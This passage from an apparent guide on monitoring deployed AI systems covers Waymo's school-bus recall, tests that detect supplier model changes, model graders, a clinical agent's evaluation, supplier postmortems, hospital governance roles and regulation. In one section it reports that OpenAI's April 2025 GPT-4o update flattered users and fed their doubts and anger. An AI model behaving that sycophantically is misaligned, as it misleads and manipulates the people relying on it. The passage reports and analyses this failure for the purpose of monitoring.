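Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a working feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed a different component, which predicts the behaviour of other road users, and as a result the feature sometimes treated a waiting car as an obstruction to the bus.

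The first known event was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, tested a correction and installed it in stages on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Rolling back the August release would presumably have stopped the behaviour sooner, but Waymo would have lost any other improvements it contained.

Violations continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car correctly stopped for the bus and sent its fallback, a remote human assistant, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

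The Austin school district also recorded violations on 11, 13 and 19 December, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district had earlier counted five violations between Waymo's letter of 5 November and a memo of 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, but some of those cars may not yet have had the update. In early December, Waymo and the district spent four hours testing two cars with seven buses, and two or three more violations followed. A short test like this can't rule out a rare error. If a car fails once in 500 encounters, 50 staged encounters will all go well about 90% of the time.

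In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete. The update may still have corrected the original fault while other causes, such as the assistant's wrong answer in January, continued to produce violations. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the original fault, while Austin alone had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

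To judge the fix, Waymo has to count every illegal pass, whatever its cause, and divide by the number of times its cars met a stopped school bus. Citations are a weaker measure because they depend on cameras and police review. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

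## Monitoring products built on another company's language model

Many organisations now build products on a language model that another company trains and runs. The product sends text to the supplier's servers and receives text back. The supplier can alter or replace the model, sometimes without notice. The deployer has neither the training data nor a copy of the model, so it can't restore a version that the supplier has withdrawn. Two identical requests can get different answers, and free text often has no single correct answer.

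Suppose the invented hospital gives its nurses an assistant that answers questions about medicines. For each question, the assistant searches the hospital's guidelines, adds the passages it finds to a page of standing instructions, and sends these with the question to the supplier's model.

### Finding which part changed

The assistant's answers can get worse because nurses ask about new drugs, the pharmacy revises the guidelines, the hospital's developers edit the instructions, or the supplier changes the model or its servers. The shift tests described earlier can show that the questions have changed, but not whether that change made the answers worse.

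The hospital can separate the causes if it has saved old questions together with the retrieved passages and the instructions. Suppose pharmacists judged 92% of sampled answers correct in March and 84% in September. The team runs the March questions again, bringing in one September component at a time:

| Questions | Documents | Instructions | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | March (stored answers) | 92% |
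| March | March | March | September | 91% |
| March | March | September | September | 91% |
| March | September | September | September | 85% |
| September | September | September | September | 84% |

Most of the loss comes with the September documents, perhaps because the pharmacy moved doses into tables that the search program can't read. The pharmacists have to grade the last two rows against the September guidelines, since a revised guideline can change the correct answer. Changes can also interact, so the team should test them in a different order before it attributes the loss to one of them.

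A supplier investigating its own product faces the same problem. In October 2025, after users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had got worse, its developers spent a week testing possible causes. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that they found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions had grown long enough for the product to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowered quality each time. Users had also connected more tools. Two months of changes to the model's instructions had done no measurable harm.

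### Fixing the model version

Suppliers usually offer dated versions of a model as well as a general name that points to the latest one. A deployer should use a dated version where it can, and test the next version before the supplier retires the old one.

A model name that includes a date doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour, because the supplier may still change the hardware, the software that runs the model, or its hidden instructions. For example, the chatbot Grok received altered instructions on the social network X in three incidents in 2025. Its developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

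Deployers can test for such changes from outside. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers sent models the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly even between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches and on different chips, so the researchers compared averages. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers offer particular models, for over four months. They found 36 likely changes at six suppliers in about 31 endpoint-years of tracking, slightly more than one per endpoint per year.

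Most suppliers don't reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore use only the tokens themselves. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, the probability of producing it is

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score and $T$ is 0.01. Each appears half the time. If a small change to the model puts one of them ahead by 0.02, its odds become $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ to 1, and it appears 88% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same change would raise its share only to 50.5%. The method looks for prompts that produce such ties and repeats them later. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them.

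Both tests can show that something has changed, but the deployer needs its own test cases to tell whether the product's answers have got worse.

### A private set of test cases

The hospital's test set should include ordinary questions from nurses, rare questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, questions the assistant once got wrong, and some it should decline to answer. Because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, each case needs a list of requirements instead of a single reference answer. For a question about a painkiller, the answer might have to give the maximum daily dose, mention kidney disease and agree with the current guideline.

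The hospital shouldn't publish the cases, because a supplier could then train on them, deliberately or not. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list this problem, called contamination, among those that make language models hard to evaluate. The team should run the cases on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and before every change to the instructions, the search program or the model version.

Random variation makes a single run hard to interpret. If the assistant has a 90% chance of answering each of 200 cases correctly, the standard deviation of the score is 2.1 percentage points, by the formula used for the control charts, and that of the difference between two runs is 3.0 points. A real fall of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Running every case five times before and after a change reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.3 points. It will usually be even lower, because the assistant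 will nearly always pass some cases and fail others. Repetition doesn't show how the assistant handles kinds of question that are missing from the set.

For this reason, pharmacists should also review a random sample of live answers, including ones nobody complained about. For each answer, the log should hold the question, the retrieved passages and their dates, the instructions, the model version and settings, and the raw output. These records may contain patients' details, so the hospital has to restrict who can read them.

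### What the 2023 ChatGPT study measured

A well-known study illustrates how much a result can depend on the test cases. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. For the paper's first draft, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

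The original test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) tested 500 composite numbers instead and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A program that always answers "prime" would score 100% on the original list and 50% on an even mixture of primes and composites, without being able to tell them apart.

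Chen and colleagues' revised study tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 did much better than guessing on this list. Narayanan and Kapoor found no such skill, perhaps because they had left out composites with factors below 30, which are easier to recognise.

They also objected to the first draft's test of code, which failed any answer with extra text around the program and never checked whether the program was correct. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of ability. They acknowledge that a product that relies on the old behaviour can stop working either way, so the distinction matters less to a deployer.

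### Grading with another model

Experts can't read thousands of answers every week, so many teams have another language model grade them. The grader receives the question, the answer and the list of requirements, and judges whether the answer meets each one.

To check the grader, experts should grade a random sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. The team then calculates the share of good answers the grader passes, $s$, and the share of bad answers it wrongly passes, $b$. If $q$ is the true share of good answers, the product's apparent score is

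$$\text{score}=s\,q+b\,(1-q)$$

Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are good. A grader that passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones gives the assistant a score of 87.5%. If the grader's supplier releases a stricter version that passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, the score falls to 81.5%, although the assistant is as good as before. The team can detect this by having the new grader score stored answers that the old one has already graded. It should also keep the grader on a fixed version and record that version with every score.

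Rearranging the formula to $q=(\text{score}-b)/(s-b)$ recovers 90% in both cases, but only if the team knows $b$ accurately. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about 20 bad ones. If the grader passed 4 of them, the true value of $b$ could be from about 8% to 42%, so experts usually have to find and grade more bad answers.

### An agent embedded in health records

Canvas Medical, an American supplier of health-record software, has published an unusually detailed account of such a routine. Its agent, Hyperscribe, uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic to turn the audio of a consultation into entries in the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a prescription.

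*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent's notes were graded. Twenty clinicians worked on 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes from different versions of the agent, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, a list of weighted requirements. A second clinician independently did the same. A model then scored each note from 0 to 1 on every requirement, and the note's overall score was the weighted average.

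The team accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Among these, the median gap between the two notes was 83 points, partly because the rule had excluded rubrics that failed to separate them. The scores hardly varied between runs, but a grader can make the same mistake every time.

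The researchers also had a model write one rubric per case, at about 2 cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, to measure how similarly two rubrics ranked the same ten notes. For the first four versions of the agent, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's and the model's. For the last three versions, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and the model's.

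Shah and colleagues attribute the second result partly to "ceiling compression," meaning that clinicians' rankings differ more when most notes score near 100%. They also credit improvement in the model's rubrics, which seems wrong because each case had only one such rubric and only the notes changed. The same model also applied every rubric, so the comparison can't show whether clinicians grading by hand would have agreed with the model.

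The companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), reports that the team tested each change before release, running seven versions on all 823 cases at about $3,600 per version. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% while Canvas revised its instructions and data structures, then rose to about 95% when it adopted the suppliers' newer models. Changing the supplier's model can evidently improve a product more than the deployer's own work. But a quarter of the notes from the last three versions still scored about 81% or less, which the median does not show.

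Clinicians using the agent with patients sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. One wrote that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The logs covered each stage of processing, so engineers could trace this kind of error to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-recognition service, and clinicians reported the error only twice more afterwards. Clinicians also found that they couldn't stop a paused recording, a fault that scoring the notes against a rubric would not reveal.

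Over the period, error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, and praise rose from 14% to 45%. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the clinicians who commented were volunteers and early users, and the paper doesn't give the number of errors per consultation. Canvas also funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

### Suppliers' own accounts of lost quality

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the usual tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down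 ratings to the training signals. The trial also relied partly on such ratings, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please people. A deployer that judges its product mainly by users' ratings is also unlikely to detect this problem.

Faults in the servers can be harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. The second sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, could make the model drop the most probable next token.

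Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A deployer's tests could easily have missed it too. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a test of 200 requests would have included fewer than two misdirected ones on average. The share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, so a deployer should run its tests through the same platform as its product.

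A team that relied on Anthropic to report a fault in its models in 2025 would have waited weeks. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) recorded on 9 September that Anthropic had acknowledged a fault that affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month. On 12 September, Anthropic named Opus 3 as another affected model on the incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes made in March and April 2026 to the product built around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. The changes also affected companies using Anthropic's kit for building agents, but not those that sent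 requests directly to the model.

The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the limit. It now runs broad tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions. Deployers can do the same because they control their own instructions, even if they control nothing else.

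### Telling users what has changed

Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases where users can't tell why the same input now gives a different output. There may be no record of the reason, or the explanation may be too technical to use or in documents that a nurse can't reach during a shift. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every update would overwhelm users, while announcing none would leave them relying on outdated expectations. They propose disclosing changes that pass a threshold, which can differ between groups of users.

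A change in the average score would be a poor threshold for the hospital's assistant because a new version, like a retrained alert, can score as well as the old one but make mistakes that staff haven't learned to catch. The team should compare the answers case by case and tell nurses about any change that could alter what they do, such as a new way of stating doses. Pharmacists who maintain the assistant could receive the full list of changes.

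OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Anthropic explained its lower default reasoning setting in a message inside Claude Code and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default even as complaints continued. A notice is more useful if it states what users should do differently.

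## Dividing the work between teams and organisations

Curation, monitoring and repair need people from several teams, and a fault in one team's work often shows up first in another's. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on such systems in banking, financial technology, industry and e-commerce. Six of the groups reported problems with corrupted, missing or out-of-date data, the most common kind of failure. Data engineers usually checked the data, while the machine-learning team watched the predictions. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that loaded the source data, several steps earlier. Such searches take less time when someone is responsible for each step and records changes to it.

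### Who decides what

The table lists the main roles for the invented hospital alert.

| Role | Decides | Leaves on record | What fails if the role is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner, such as the laboratory manager | Which data the alert may use, and when a source may change | Sources, units, codes and dated notices of changes | The laboratory changes its units without telling the model's team |
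| Labelling lead | What counts as a case, and how reviewers settle disagreements | Dated instructions and agreement figures | Reviewers use different definitions, and the result looks like drift |
| Subject expert, such as a senior ward doctor | How many false alerts are worth one more case found | Reasons for the threshold and the tolerated drop in performance | Engineers choose a threshold that produces more alerts than nurses can answer |
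| Data engineer | How to check inputs, and when to block a faulty feed | Software versions, failed lookups and repairs | The system fills gaps with averages and nobody notices |
| Model owner | Whether to keep, recalibrate, retrain or roll back the model | Baseline, versions, monitoring results and actions | Measurements cross their limits and nobody acts |
| Independent reviewer | Whether the evidence justifies release or continued use | Findings, objections and replies | The people who built the model judge their own work |
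| Person who can switch the alert off | When to suspend it and when to restore it | Time, reason, fallback and conditions for restarting | A harmful alert runs until the next committee meeting |

One person can hold several of these roles, but the model owner shouldn't also be the independent reviewer. A hospital with only one qualified person could exchange reviewers with a neighbouring hospital.

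Each decision should have one named person responsible for it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of American hospitals using predictive AI held more than one person or body accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter held four accountable. Several reviewers may catch more errors, but each may also assume that another is watching. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends both a named clinical owner and an oversight body with clinical, technical, safety, privacy and legal expertise. This works if the body approves the alert's intended use and limits in advance and leaves the owner free to act on an alarm.

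The person who can switch the alert off needs a deputy and must be able to do it at any hour without the supplier's permission. Restarting the alert can take longer, and the hospital might first require the model owner to explain what caused the problem and the independent reviewer to agree that the fix works.

### A monitoring plan for the invented alert

Most of the limits in this sample plan come from the alert's baseline, which is about 310 alerts a week, 30% of them true, and a sensitivity of 80%. The other limits are illustrative. The last column gives the time allowed for deciding what to do, because the repair may take longer.

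| Measure | Limit | Interval | Owner | Decision due within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm reported, or alert not running | Any report | Immediate | Person who can switch the alert off | 1 hour |
| Median glucose from each analyser | 20% above or below baseline | Daily | Data engineer | 4 hours |
| Patients without a glucose result | Outside 2.8–5.2% | Weekly | Data engineer | 1 working day |
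| Number of alerts | Outside 260–360 | Weekly | Model owner | 1 working day |
| Positive predictive value | Below 22.2%, or cumulative sum above 7 points | Weekly | Model owner | 2 working days |
| Median time to answer an alert | Over 30 minutes | Weekly | Subject expert | 1 week |
| Sensitivity, from an audit of 300 unflagged patients a month | Below 75% over the past 12 months | Quarterly | Labelling lead runs the audit, model owner decides | 1 week |
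| Predicted cases divided by actual cases | Outside 0.8–1.25 over the past 12 months | Quarterly | Model owner | 2 weeks |
| Change log, results by patient group, missed deadlines | Any unrecorded change, unexplained gap between groups or missed deadline | Yearly | Independent reviewer | 1 month |

If an owner misses a deadline, the alarm should pass automatically to the person who can switch the alert off. The hospital can test this by sending a practice alarm on a weekend. Without such a rule, staff can detect a problem and then do nothing about it. One practitioner told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had found an anomaly.

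The sensitivity audit takes the most work. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per record, reviewing 300 records a month takes 75 hours, a third of the time that nurses spend answering the alerts. The audit is also slow to produce a precise estimate. After three months, it would cover 900 unflagged patients and find about 10 missed cases, so the margin of error for sensitivity would still be about 10 percentage points.

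A hospital can check its plan for gaps against the six categories of monitoring in Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The team based the categories on three workshops and 87 papers. Most of the measures in the table are functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. The plan has one measure for operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is running, and one for human-factors monitoring, which covers how people and the system interact. It has none for security, compliance with laws and policies, or large-scale impacts. The hospital might add checks on who has looked up patients' scores and on whether answering alerts takes nurses away from other patients.

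### Central teams, product teams and independent review

A team attached to one product knows the ward and the model's history, so it can often recognise the cause of a problem quickly. But it tends to choose its own measures, and it has an incentive to believe that its product works. A central team can apply the same definitions everywhere and notice, for example, that six models depend on one laboratory feed. However, it knows each product less well, and products may have to wait for its attention. Independent reviewers have less stake in the result but depend on others for data and context. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on live monitoring in medicine, so hospitals have to rely largely on reasoning and other organisations' accounts when choosing between these arrangements.

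Inova Health, a hospital group in Virginia, centralised its monitoring because it had too many systems to manage by hand. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova had about 70 AI features in use and was adding 12 or more a month. Staff had kept the inventory in spreadsheets, and suppliers' reports covered one feature at a time, which made the features hard to compare. Inova first chose measures separately for each product, then worked with Signal 1, which supplies its monitoring platform, to write standard sets for different types of AI. Inova's chief data and AI officer says these cover about 95% of what an application needs.

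That 95% is an estimate by an executive whose organisation helped to develop the platform, and it doesn't show how many faults the measures find. The remaining 5% may include the hardest choices, such as what counts as a case. Adding tools to the monitoring system took six to eight weeks. If each tool takes that long, Inova must prepare 17 to 22 at once to keep up with 12 new ones a month.

Inova couldn't give every feature the thorough audit that the sample plan sets out for the alert. Auditing 70 features at 75 hours each would take 5,250 hours a month, the work of about 33 full-time reviewers. A central team therefore has to rank its systems by the harm they could do and reserve full audits for the most dangerous.

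Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York with more than 100 AI uses, ranks its systems this way. Its assurance laboratory, an independent team, tests higher-risk tools for accuracy, bias and possible harm before release and monitors them afterwards. It makes a recommendation to a separate governance team. However, Mount Sinai says the laboratory also works with start-ups and pharmaceutical companies. If Mount Sinai considers using a client's product, someone outside the laboratory should review it.

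The laboratory's work takes a lot of staff time, so Mount Sinai is trying Signal 1's platform on four very different technologies. It wants to know whether the platform can match its existing checks with less effort before deciding how widely to use it. The trial was about six weeks old when TechTarget described it and had not produced results.

Large banks commonly have one group that develops models and another that validates them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find errors, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. Internal auditors generally check that the whole process is rigorous rather than repeat the validation. If a model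 matters little, the guidance allows a bank to just list it, monitor it, and watch for conditions that would make it important.

According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, and the organisation chart matters less. This is partly right, because a separate department that approves everything adds no protection. But outsiders can't easily judge rigour, and a reviewer whose manager wants to launch the model has a reason to be lenient. A separate reporting line reduces that pressure. (The guidance isn't enforceable, is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and leaves out generative AI.)

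Combining all three arrangements seems best for the hospital alert. The product team would run the weekly checks, a central team would keep the inventory and the common definitions, and a reviewer from outside both teams would examine each new version and the yearly results.

### What the provider knows and what the deployer sees

When a hospital buys a model, some of these roles belong to another company. In 2024, 80% of American hospitals with predictive AI used models from their health-record supplier, according to Chang and colleagues. The provider knows the training data, the design and the changes in each release, and may be able to compare scores across customers. The deployer knows which patients became ill, how staff responded and when the laboratory bought a new analyser.

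Suppose the alert's positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20% in the week of a new release. The hospital suspects the release but can't see other customers' scores. If the provider finds that scores jumped on the day of the release at all 40 of its customers, the release is the likely cause. If they jumped only at this hospital, the hospital should first check its own feeds and settings. If scores didn't change anywhere, the hospital should look for a change in its patients or in how staff record the condition, neither of which the provider can see.

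The contract has to make this comparison possible. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists data access, software versions, updates, auditability and responsibility after an adverse event among the matters to settle before buying. For the alert, the provider might agree to:

- describe the training patients and the definition of a case, and give results by patient group;
- attach a version number to every score;
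- give 30 days' notice of an update and let the hospital run the new version silently first;
- keep the old version available for 90 days afterwards;
- respond to a report of serious harm within an hour.

In return, the hospital would report outcomes using the agreed definition and tell the provider about new equipment or changes in how it records diagnoses. The contract should also state who pays for audits and who keeps the logs and for how long, and it should allow the hospital to suspend the alert without a penalty. Hospitals need the right to publish their results. In outside tests, Epic's first sepsis model was much less accurate than the company had reported, and a contract that forbids publication could keep such a finding from other buyers.

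Privacy limits what the two sides can exchange. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. The hospital can often send counts instead. A monthly table with the number of patients and the estimated number of true cases in each of ten score bands is enough to check calibration and approximate the AUROC.

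An organisation that contracts with a supplier for a model still needs to do its own checks. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of the deployed version, even when the supplier provides documents and updates. The Federal Reserve encourages banks to validate purchased models and monitor their results, even though the supplier may withhold the code, data or methods.

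### What organisations actually monitor

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they check at least some of it. Chang and colleagues give these figures for 2024:

| | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked at least some models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Checked all or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Didn't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |

These answers probably overstate how much hospitals continue to monitor their models. A single check a month after launch could count as "evaluation or monitoring", and hospitals reported on themselves. Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey, although the researchers weighted the results to allow for this. At 18% of hospitals, the respondent didn't know whether anyone checked the models after launch. This may be the most worrying result, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the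 hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer.

An often-quoted study in *Health Affairs* gives a lower figure: 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. The study used the 2023 round of the same survey but counted the answers differently, so the gap between its 61% and Chang and colleagues' 82% a year later is not a one-year rise in testing. By Chang and colleagues' count, the share of hospitals that tested any model for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%, while the share that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71%.

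In six of the seven focus groups, teams tracked the model's predictions, for example whether the share of positive answers had jumped. Only three tracked accuracy against known outcomes. Two had diagrams of how data moved through the system, but one of these teams still took a few months to notice that a filter was removing a quarter of its data. Many teams relied on other staff to report odd results. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." The researchers recruited through professional networks and online groups for people who run such systems, so ordinary practice may well be weaker.

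Teams also have little evidence to help them choose monitoring tools. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers and industry documents, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method or tool offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in a live system. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which real faults its tool has found, how soon it found them, and how many false alarms it raised.

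### Costs and incentives

Rao and colleagues' workshops help explain why practice falls short. Participants said that there were few trusted standards for methods, that they couldn't see inside other companies' models, and that systems changed faster than staff could check them. Monitoring also requires money, computing time and expert labour. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual review of research on people. Because these views come from people who attended workshops on monitoring, they identify obstacles but don't show how common each one is.

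Incentives may be harder to fix than methods. A supplier has little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. An organisation that reports a failure risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, while the benefit goes mostly to others using the same product. Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system and who should repair it. A contract can settle these responsibilities between one hospital and one supplier, but it doesn't give either a reason to warn other hospitals.

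### Local monitoring and shared registries

A shared registry would collect results from many hospitals that use the same model. In 2025, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of American health organisations and technology companies, planned to add local performance results to its national registry of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Participating hospitals would agree on measures so that buyers could compare results. They would also have to agree on definitions, because changing the definition of sepsis alone can change a model's AUROC.

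Small hospitals need shared results most, because the model or the patients may change before they have enough cases of their own to measure performance. A rural hospital that used the alert on 200 patients a month, with the same prevalence and accuracy as the larger hospital, would have 10 true cases and about 27 alerts a month. Even if staff reviewed every record, they would need about two years to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, and a year to measure positive predictive value as precisely.

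Twenty-five such hospitals together have 250 true cases a month, enough to measure their combined sensitivity to within 5 percentage points every month. But the combined figure can hide a failure at one hospital. If sensitivity is 80% at 24 of the hospitals and 40% at the other, the average is 78.4%, too close to 80% for anyone to notice the problem.

Statisticians can combine a hospital's own result with the registry average, a method called partial pooling. The weight on the hospital's own result is

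$$w=\frac{b^2}{b^2+s^2}$$

where $b$ is the standard deviation of true sensitivity between hospitals and $s$ is the standard error of the hospital's own estimate. Suppose the registry average is 80%, $b$ is 5 points, and the rural hospital's alert catches 5 of its first 10 cases. With so few cases, $s$ is about 12.6 points and $w$ is 0.14, so the combined estimate is 76%. If the alert has caught only 25 of 50 cases by the fifth month, $w$ rises to 0.44 and the estimate falls to 67%. The method avoids an overreaction to a few bad results, but it assumes that the rural hospital resembles the others. If its patients are very different, the first estimate will be too reassuring.

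The hospital can still do some checks alone, because they need few patients. If a laboratory changes its units, staff will see the change in the median glucose within days. They can also investigate every report of serious harm. A sensible division is for each hospital to check its own feeds, settings and incidents, while a registry measures accuracy and looks for faults that many hospitals share.

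However, the hospitals that need a registry most may not be in it. The founding members of CHAI's project include the Cleveland Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine, which are large and well staffed. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals used predictive AI less often, and that small hospitals were less likely to test it locally for accuracy and bias. Paige Nong, who led the *Health Affairs* study, told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. A registry without such hospitals can't show how well its average applies to them.

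Outside laboratories could supply the missing staff. UMass Chan Medical School's *AI Assurance Lab* offers testing and continuous monitoring to other organisations, and CHAI has said that some of the laboratories it works with will be able to help providers with few resources. These laboratories can have conflicts of interest too. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that CHAI requires the ones it certifies to disclose such conflicts, and that Mount Sinai both partners with and invests in one of them, BeeKeeperAI. Many small hospitals will probably go without reviews if each has to pay for its own, so a registry that wants their results may have to fund reviewers to visit them.

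## What regulators require and how far the duties reach

A contract or a registry binds only the organisations that join it. Laws apply more widely, but several of the best-known documents have no legal force, and some binding duties haven't taken effect yet. The table shows the legal position in November 2026.

| Regime | Who has duties | Main duties | Evidence to keep | Consequences of failure | Status |
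|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Manage data, monitor use, report serious incidents | Technical documents for 10 years, logs for at least 6 months | Correction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Binding, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Manufacturers | Monitor devices after sale, report serious incidents and trends | Surveillance plan and reports | Corrective action, withdrawal or recall | Binding and in force |
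| US device reporting rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Report deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report some malfunctions | Files on each event | Recall or enforcement | Binding and in force |
| US guidance on change-control plans | Manufacturers that want a plan | Specify changes and tests in advance | Test results for each change | A change outside the plan may need a new application | Guidance not binding, though the plans have a basis in statute |
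| British device rules and NHS standards | Manufacturers and NHS organisations | Monitor devices, manage clinical risk | Surveillance plan, record of hazards | Corrective action or restrictions on sale | Binding and in force; the 2026 reforms are not yet law |
| US bank guidance | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Validate and monitor models | List of models, validation records | None for departing from the guidance alone | Not binding |
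| US vehicle rules | Manufacturers and operators | Report crashes, remedy safety defects | Crash reports, defect filings | Recall and civil penalties | Binding and in force |

### European duties on data, use and monitoring

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that scores people's creditworthiness and AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

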